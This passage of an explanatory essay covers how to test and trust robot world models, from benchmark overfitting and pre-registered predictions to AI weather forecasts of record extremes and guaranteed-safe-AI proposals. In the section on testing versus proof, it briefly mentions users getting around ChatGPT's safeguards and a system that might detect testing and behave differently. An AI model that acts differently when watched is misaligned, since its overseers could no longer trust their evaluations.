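| Overall, full episode | 28.3 points | 10.4 points |
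| Physical state, first 30 seconds | 16.9 points | −0.1 points |
| Physical state, full episode | 18.2 points | −13.5 points |

The paper's text gives the figure as 6.8, but its table of results gives 6.6. On YAM, the model has no lead in predicting outcomes.

Duan and colleagues think the reason is that GE-Sim 2.0 started from a model trained on the AgiBot G1, a robot that resembles the G2 in shape and appearance much more than YAM does. All the models received further training for each robot, but the earlier training gives GE-Sim 2.0 a domain advantage on the G2, meaning that it does better in a setting close to the one it was first trained on.

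Several of the benchmark's authors also have a stake in the results. The authors come from NVIDIA, three universities and AgiBot, which makes the G2. Two of their names, L. Chen and N. Wang, also appear on the author list for GE-Sim 2.0, and five appear on the list for DreamDojo, another model in the test. This doesn't show that anyone favoured a model, and DreamDojo came only third on the G2 in the first 30 seconds. But an outsider can't rule out that knowledge of the test tasks influenced the design of either model, so an independent test would be more useful than usual.

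Familiarity with AgiBot robots is not a complete explanation either, because Cosmos 3 and DreamDojo had also trained on AgiBot recordings and did much worse on the G2. GE-Sim 2.0 differs from them in other ways, such as drawing the planned position of each gripper onto the camera image. Duan and colleagues suggest that this drawing helps but don't claim to have isolated its effect.

The G2 and YAM tests also differ in more than the robot. The YAM test has no water-pouring task, so the two overall scores average different tasks. The researchers recorded the G2 training data for the benchmark, but for YAM they used a public dataset with different scenes and cameras. That dataset contained only joint positions, so they had to calculate the gripper positions and estimate the camera settings from the videos. GE-Sim 2.0 needs those settings to draw the gripper in the right place, and errors in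 them could have hurt it more than its rivals. Its overall score fell by 8 points between the G2 and YAM, while Cosmos 3's rose by 5, so GE-Sim 2.0's own weakness doesn't fully explain the change.

The domain advantage, if real, isn't necessarily benchmark overfitting. If GE-Sim 2.0 were overfitted, it would do worse on new G2 episodes of the same kind, whereas YAM tests the broader ability to work with different robots. The advantage would still be useful to a laboratory that owns a G2.

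Two other results count against the idea that GE-Sim 2.0 is good only at WorldOracle's main test. It keeps a 16-point lead on the G2 episodes generated by a policy, and its developers report first place on the WorldArena leaderboard, which uses a different robot in a simulator. Neither result is conclusive, because the same team recorded both sets of G2 episodes and many entries compete for first place on a public leaderboard. To settle the question, another laboratory could record the four tasks on its own G2. If the lead stayed near 20 points on those recordings, the change of robot would explain the narrow margin on YAM. If the lead shrank, overfitting to the original recordings would become a serious possibility.

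### Private tests and limits on submissions

If the organisers keep the test cases private and run the models themselves, developers can't train on those cases. But then outsiders can't find mistakes in the test. The unclear prompts in Physics-IQ, for example, would have been much harder to discover if the benchmark had been private. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the organisers must send it the opening image and the commands, so they can keep only the outcome secret.

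Limiting submissions reduces the excess from luck. On the 300 reaches, a group gains an expected 3.4 points from luck if it enters five equally good versions, compared with 7.2 if it enters 100. But if 100 groups enter one version each, the winning score is still the best of 100, so luck still inflates it. A limit also slows honest work and is hard to enforce against a group that opens extra accounts. Organisers can reduce the problem further by asking each group how many versions it tested and by retesting the top few models on cases not used for the ranking.

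### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competitions where people submit many times. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, the entrant who submits random lists would nearly always see the same number and could not tell which lists to reverse, so the voting trick would fail. But an honest developer who improves a model by three points would also see no change. A smaller margin would allow finer comparisons but reveal more about the test.

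The reusable holdout also limits what a developer learns. Each time the developer asks for a score, a program calculates it on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, the model has probably overfitted, and the program returns the hidden score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the comparison, and it stops answering after a set number of large differences.

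Adding noise to the reported scores lets developers test on the hidden cases many times with little risk of overfitting to them. However, the noise makes small improvements harder to see, and the mathematical guarantees usually require far more test cases than a robot laboratory can record. Neither method helps if the hidden cases have already leaked into training.

### Fresh tests and a second judge

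The most direct check is to test the winner on new cases. If its 57% came entirely from luck, a test on about 400 new reaches would detect the seven-point drop to 50% four times out of five. Running those reaches would take 16 hours of human work at the pace of the OpenVLA trials that Ma and colleagues cite.

The ImageNet study showed that a new test can be harder than the old one, and the same may be true of the new reaches. The team should therefore also test a model that nobody tuned on the old test. Suppose the winner falls from 85% to 76%, while the untuned model falls from 78% to 75%. Greater difficulty might explain roughly three points of the winner's drop, leaving about six for overfitting or luck. Several untuned models would give a more reliable estimate, because models don't all lose the same amount on a harder test.

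Recht and colleagues describe a cleaner method that nobody seemed to have used for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The creators of a benchmark collect a larger test set at the start, divide it at random and hide one part for several years. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably adapted to it. The cup team could record 600 reaches and publish only 300. This would double the recording work, and the team could use the hidden half only a few times before it became another tuning set.

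Fresh cases don't help if the model has learned to fool the judge, so the developers should also use a second judge, which they keep out of training and out of every choice between versions. If a new version gains ten points with the original judge but none with the second, the gain is suspect. Two VLMs can share a weakness, so people still need to label a sample of the videos.

### Predictions recorded before the outcomes exist

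The strongest protection against contamination is to make predictions before anyone knows the answers. The cup team sets up a scene, photographs it and fixes the commands the arm will follow. The world model predicts the chance that the arm will lift the cup, and the team stores the prediction with a third party before the arm moves. The outcome can't be in the model's training data or known to its developers, because it hasn't happened yet.

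This procedure requires a robot, people to run it and a scene that stays still while the model generates its rollouts, which may take minutes. The team must also count every trial, because dropping awkward ones afterwards would reintroduce selection. A developer who registers predictions from 100 models and publicises only the most accurate has the same seven-point advantage as before, so the team should name one model in advance or report the results of all 100.

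Once the team publishes the outcomes, later models can train on them, so the next check needs new trials. Registration also doesn't make up for testing in a narrow setting. If every trial uses the same arm at the same table, a model can predict all the outcomes correctly without having seen them and still fail on another robot.

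## Deciding how far success across tasks justifies trust

A model that gets every registered prediction right may still fail on the next one. Statistics can limit how often that will happen, under strict conditions. Suppose the cup team's model predicts the outcomes of 300 reaches and is right every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A higher failure rate would make the run even less likely, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

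1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

One failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet later. If all 300 reaches are for one cup in one afternoon, they provide much less evidence than the formula assumes. The team must also choose the model before the test. If it tests 20 versions that each have a true failure rate of 1% and fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will complete 300 reaches without a failure. Retraining the model restarts the count, because nobody has tested the new version.

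### From trials to task families

However many reaches the model predicts correctly, they give no information about pouring. For a claim about new kinds of task, the team has to count task families instead of trials. It first sets a pass mark, such as predicting 80% of outcomes correctly. If it then draws n families at random from all those it cares about, and the model passes every one, the 95% lower limit on the share of families it would pass is 0.05^(1/n):

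| Families tested, all passed | Lower limit for a new family |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 22 | 87% |
| 59 | 95% |

Model H, from the earlier example, was right more than 60% of the time in all four of its families. Even if the team had set 60% as the pass mark in advance and drawn the four families at random, it could claim only that H would pass in at least 47% of families. More trials in the same four families would not raise that 47%.

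The task families in a benchmark are rarely a random sample, because nobody has a list of everything a robot might do with objects. Organisers choose tasks that their robot can attempt and a judge can score, which probably leaves out many of the hardest ones. The four different kinds of motion in *WorldOracle* are more informative than a random draw that happened to produce four kinds of lifting, but the 47% figure has no basis without random selection.

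The limit also depends on what counts as a family. Success at 59 ways of grasping a cup would support a limit of 95% if each way were a separate family, but only 5% if all 59 belonged to the same family.

A team can get a true random sample if it narrows its claim. The café from the earlier example could record every kind of job its staff give the robot over a month, draw 22 at random and test the model on those. If the model passed all 22, the café could rely on the 87% limit for that month's kinds of work, but not for new kinds of work that a new menu might bring.

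### Varied, predicted and severe evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued that some successes count for more than others. In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840), William Whewell gave special weight to a theory's success in explaining a different class of facts from the one that suggested it. He called this a consilience of inductions. One of his examples was Newton's law of gravitation, which was inferred from the motions of the planets and the moon but also explained the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis.

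On this view, a correct prediction about pouring adds much more support than success on ten more ways of lifting a cup, provided the prediction comes from what the model learned from other tasks. A large network trained on lifting, drawers, towels and pouring may have learned four separate sets of rules, much as Vafa and colleagues' orbit model produced a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Training on three of these task families and testing on the fourth comes closer to what Whewell had in mind.

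A theory can unify many kinds of facts and still fail on others. Newton's law of gravitation explained the tides and the return of comets, but its prediction of Mercury's orbit was slightly wrong. Success across varied tasks is evidence that a model has learned something general, but it can't show where the model stops working.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), asked why predicting a fact should count for more than fitting a theory to it afterwards. They compared two imaginary scientists. Annie Accommodator builds her theory from all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Annie may have fitted the noise in her data as well as the pattern, and Penny's success is evidence that she avoided this. In a simple count of successful tasks, a task family used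 to tune the model counts the same as one the developers never saw.

Hitchcock and Sober accept that Penny's advantage can disappear if we know that Annie guarded against overfitting, for example by penalising complicated theories. Annie may even have the better theory because she used more data. The cup team faces a similar trade-off when it decides, after testing, whether to retrain the model on every family. Retraining would probably improve the model, but the new version would have no held-out results of its own.

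Deborah Mayo's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) adds a way to judge each test. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with it and would very probably have agreed less well if the claim were false. Suppose a model correctly predicts the outcomes of 20 reaches in a row. If 95% of such reaches lift the cup, a model that always predicts a lift would do equally well 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If only half of them lift it, always predicting a lift would succeed about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). Only the second case is a severe test of the claim that the model uses the commands.

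Bayesian critics object that severity doesn't account for how plausible the claim was beforehand. Suppose one candidate model in 1,000 can really predict contact, and a bad model passes a certain test 5% of the time. About 50 bad models will pass along with the good one, so a model that passes is still almost certainly bad. Mayo replies that the share of good models in a pool doesn't measure how well anyone has tested a particular model. For a team choosing from a large pool, the critics' point seems more useful, and a second independent test of the 51 models would remove most of the bad ones.

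### Must a general agent contain a world model?

A mathematical result seems to offer a more direct route from success to accuracy. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent can't do well at enough different goals without having learned to predict its environment. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
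- The agent sees the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a series of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such series. For example, a maintenance robot must either complete each step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. From the agent's choices alone, someone can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most:

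|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a centred reach lifts the cup 80% of the time, and the agent must make ten such reaches, putting the cup back after each. It can aim for at most r lifts or for more than r, and its first action shows which it has chosen. Aiming for more than r is the better bet when r is 7, but aiming for at most r is better when r is 8. If the agent always makes the better choice, an observer who sees it switch between 7 and 8 can conclude that the chance of a lift is between about 74% and 84%, without seeing any reaches. More repetitions narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, so the bound includes δ.

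The result holds however the agent was trained, even if it wasn't designed around a world model. The length of the tasks matters as well as their number. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal that ends after one action without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. A benchmark with thousands of one-step tasks would therefore provide no such guarantee.

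Even for long goals, the bound is loose for rare events. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 1%, such as a cup shattering, it is at most 0.021, so the estimate could be zero or about three times the true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001, a tenth of the true probability, would require an n of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent may never need to learn some rare transitions, and these can be the ones that matter most for safety.

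The assumptions are also hard to verify by testing. The proof requires success at only a small set of goals, but these are bets like the one above, and robot benchmarks don't include them. Success at lifting, pouring and folding doesn't show that an agent would choose well between them. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, but a low average error doesn't guarantee that the estimate for any particular transition is accurate.

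The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent plans with it. It also assumes that the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues compare their result with earlier work and conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that succeeds at every task in one kitchen may therefore lack knowledge it would need in another. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the theorem beyond fully visible environments, which would bring it closer to applying to robots with cameras.

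### Weather models and broken records

Developers test learned weather models very broadly, and people then want to rely on them in unfamiliar conditions. These are world models only in the broad sense, because they predict the atmosphere without taking an agent's actions as input. They typically forecast many variables across the globe at least ten days ahead, and researchers can soon compare each forecast with the weather that followed. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that weather centres already use such models in their operations.

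Good average results did not show how well AI weather models would predict record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. On average in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all the AI models predicted wind better. But when the weather broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month, HRES predicted heat, cold and wind better than the AI models at almost every forecast length.

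The AI models also made larger errors when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data. The 2020 test included 162,751 heat records, but one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

Later studies dispute the conclusion, partly because of how the models were compared. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, like the world model that drew two faint cups. If there is a 10% chance of a record, the average will usually stay below it. Scoring the forecast only on days when the record was broken makes even a perfect average look too low. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach extremes.

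Selecting cases by their outcome also hides false alarms. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also selected cases by the forecast, with similar results. Biegert and colleagues, who include Zhang, later tested several scoring methods on the same forecasts from 2022. HRES tended to do best on observed records, while the AI models generally did better on scores that covered all cases and gave more weight to extremes. The AI models erred mostly by missing records, and HRES mostly by raising false alarms. One score ignored false alarms, while another could penalise them three times as heavily as misses.

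*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities by the same method before comparing them. GraphCast and Fuxi then provided the most information about extremes in most settings. This comparison measures how useful the forecasts could be after correction, so a user who receives the uncorrected forecast doesn't get that benefit.

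Newer AI models produce their own probabilities by generating many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two of them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, the IFS, using land temperatures from 2022. Neither kind of model gained an advantage from predicting a different quantity:

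| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Observed records for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS after statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The first column covers forecasts of different lengths and the second covers forecasts three days ahead. During the July 2022 heatwave, for example, the temperature in London exceeded every forecast in the IFS ensemble from 84 hours earlier. Statistical correction reduced such misses as much as the AI models did, but it made the IFS predict too many records. Counting only the misses would have hidden this fault. On the Brier score, which penalises both errors, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected IFS by 24% for records, compared with 14% for the corrected version.

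Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on weather that exceeded the old records by increasing margins. The AI models kept their lead over the IFS for heat and cold at almost every margin and forecast length. For wind, the lead shrank as the margin or the forecast length grew. Changing the data used as the true weather could also reverse a ranking. This may explain why the study found that the IFS predicted too many of the most extreme heat records, whereas Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few records. The two studies used different reference data for their main results, and different margins.

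For heat, the October 2026 studies give good reason to reject the general claim that AI weather models fail beyond their training range, though both cover a single year. They don't justify the same confidence about wind or other extremes. In May, before these studies appeared, KIT (2026), Zhang's university in Karlsruhe, quoted co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that physics-based models remained indispensable for the most extreme events. Most AI models also still depend on physics-based systems to combine observations into the starting state for each forecast.

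Trust is harder to justify for a robot model than for a weather model. The cup team has to run a physical trial for each new outcome, while weather services receive outcomes every day without staging any trials. The team's planner also chooses actions using the model's predictions, so it can pick actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. Weather forecasting avoids this problem because a forecast doesn't change the weather and no planner searches for conditions that the model predicts too favourably.

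### Testing or proof

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing is enough for AI systems that could cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may produce a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

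For the cup robot, the specification might forbid pressing on a person's hand with more than a certain force. The world model would have to include everything relevant to that force, and overestimate the danger where it was uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale from Level 0, with no explicit model, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and so needs no model. A trained black-box simulator, such as the cup team's video model, is at Level 1. At Level 3, human experts fully audit a model of causes and probabilities, and at Level 4, someone formally verifies that the model follows from physical laws.

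Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests, first because testers can miss serious failures. Testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A long run without failures is also limited evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles in the same conditions. That "probably" is weak, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the rate is about three per million miles. Even this limit may stop applying if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test.

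Dalrymple and colleagues also cite the history of bridges to argue for quantitative guarantees. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The example supports using theory as well as trials, though bridges face a narrower range of conditions than a general-purpose robot.

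Supporters of testing can answer that many uses are nothing like this. If the robot handles plastic cups at one table, with a person watching, a mistake does little harm and the conditions change slowly. Broad tests in those conditions, followed by monitoring, may be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues don't clearly disagree, since they want developers to bear the burden of proof above certain thresholds of risk or capability. The two sides differ most over systems that act in open-ended settings or could do great harm.

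The main objection to the proposal is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Finally, they point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

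Critics still have a good answer to the first of these replies. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps according to that model, the policy will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Limiting the risk to one in a million over a 20-step reach requires an ε of about 0.00000005. To establish this by testing, the team would need about 60 million steps without an error, and the result would still apply only to steps like those tested. The proof would be correct, but its value for ε would depend on the same kind of evidence the proof was meant to replace. For a motor or a sensor, the team could use physics to determine ε instead, but that is much harder for a person's movements or for water in a cup.

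The second reply resembles the theorem about general agents, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents for this purpose. Their bound is loose for rare events, which is a serious limitation here because a safety proof depends on those events.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a guarantee can combine strong models of the machinery with weaker models of everything else. It can cover people without a prediction of their behaviour, by requiring the system to be safe for anything they do within a stated range. An engineer could then verify, without relying on the video model, that the arm never exceeds a certain force wherever someone puts a hand.

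### Three decisions about the cup robot

A model can deserve trust for one use but not another, because different uses need different evidence, as Yu and colleagues argue, and because mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others. Suppose the cup team is considering three uses.

**Screening policies.** The team has 12 new policies and wants to run real trials on only three. In each of ten earlier batches of 12, the model's top three included the policy that later did best on the real robot. If the new batch is similar, the team can be 95% confident that the chance of this happening again is at least 74%. Picking three policies at random would include the best one only 25% of the time, so ten successes in a row are also strong evidence that the model's record isn't luck.

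The team should use the model here. A bad policy in the top three will fail its real trials, so the worst likely result is that the team misses a better one. The team should rely on the model's ranking, not its predicted success rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* found that the model ranked the policies correctly but predicted success rates that were too low. The paper also describes consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more as a milestone still to reach, so the team should keep to short tasks. In every batch, the team should run real trials on one randomly chosen reject to find out whether the model has begun to discard good policies.

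**Planning with supervision.** In the earlier example, the planner succeeded 60% of the time and a direct policy 70%. Suppose an improved model raises the planner's success rate to 80%, and the team then runs 300 supervised reaches, representative of the intended work, without a hard collision. The collision rate is then probably below about 1%, but at 1,000 reaches a day there could still be almost ten collisions daily.

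That may be acceptable with plastic cups, but not with hot coffee near customers. A sensor that stops the arm on contact would help. If it also works in 300 out of 300 staged collisions, it fails less than about 1% of the time, and the combined rate would be below one in 10,000, or one dangerous collision every ten days. We can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. The combined rate assumes that the two failures are independent, but a thin glass could cause both if it is hard for the model to predict and too fragile to trigger the sensor in time.

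The team can use the planner with plastic cups, a contact sensor and a person who can stop the arm. The planner should not compare more reaches than it compared in the trials, because a wider search could increase the exploitability gap. The team should record each predicted probability beside the outcome, and return to the direct policy if the predictions are no longer calibrated.

**Replacing real safety tests.** Suppose the team wants to show that the robot will injure someone in fewer than one in a million reaches. Testing this directly would take about three million reaches without an injury, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. The team could generate three million rollouts from the model much sooner. But if none of them included an injury, that would show only that injuries are rare in the model, which may fail to predict real ones.

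To use the rollouts as evidence, the team would have to know how often the model misses a hazard. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the team would have to test it on about 300 real hazards, staged safely with props and representative of those the robot will meet. The model would have to predict every one. The team would then have done many of the tests it hoped to avoid, and the model could still miss almost one hazard in 100. The Veo researchers recommend combining large-scale testing in the model with careful small-scale testing on hardware.

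The team should therefore keep its real safety tests and use the model to choose scenes for them, such as a hand resting beside the cup. Finding a hazard this way is useful even if the model misses others. To protect against hazards that nobody has found, the team also needs to limit the arm's speed and force regardless of what the model predicts.
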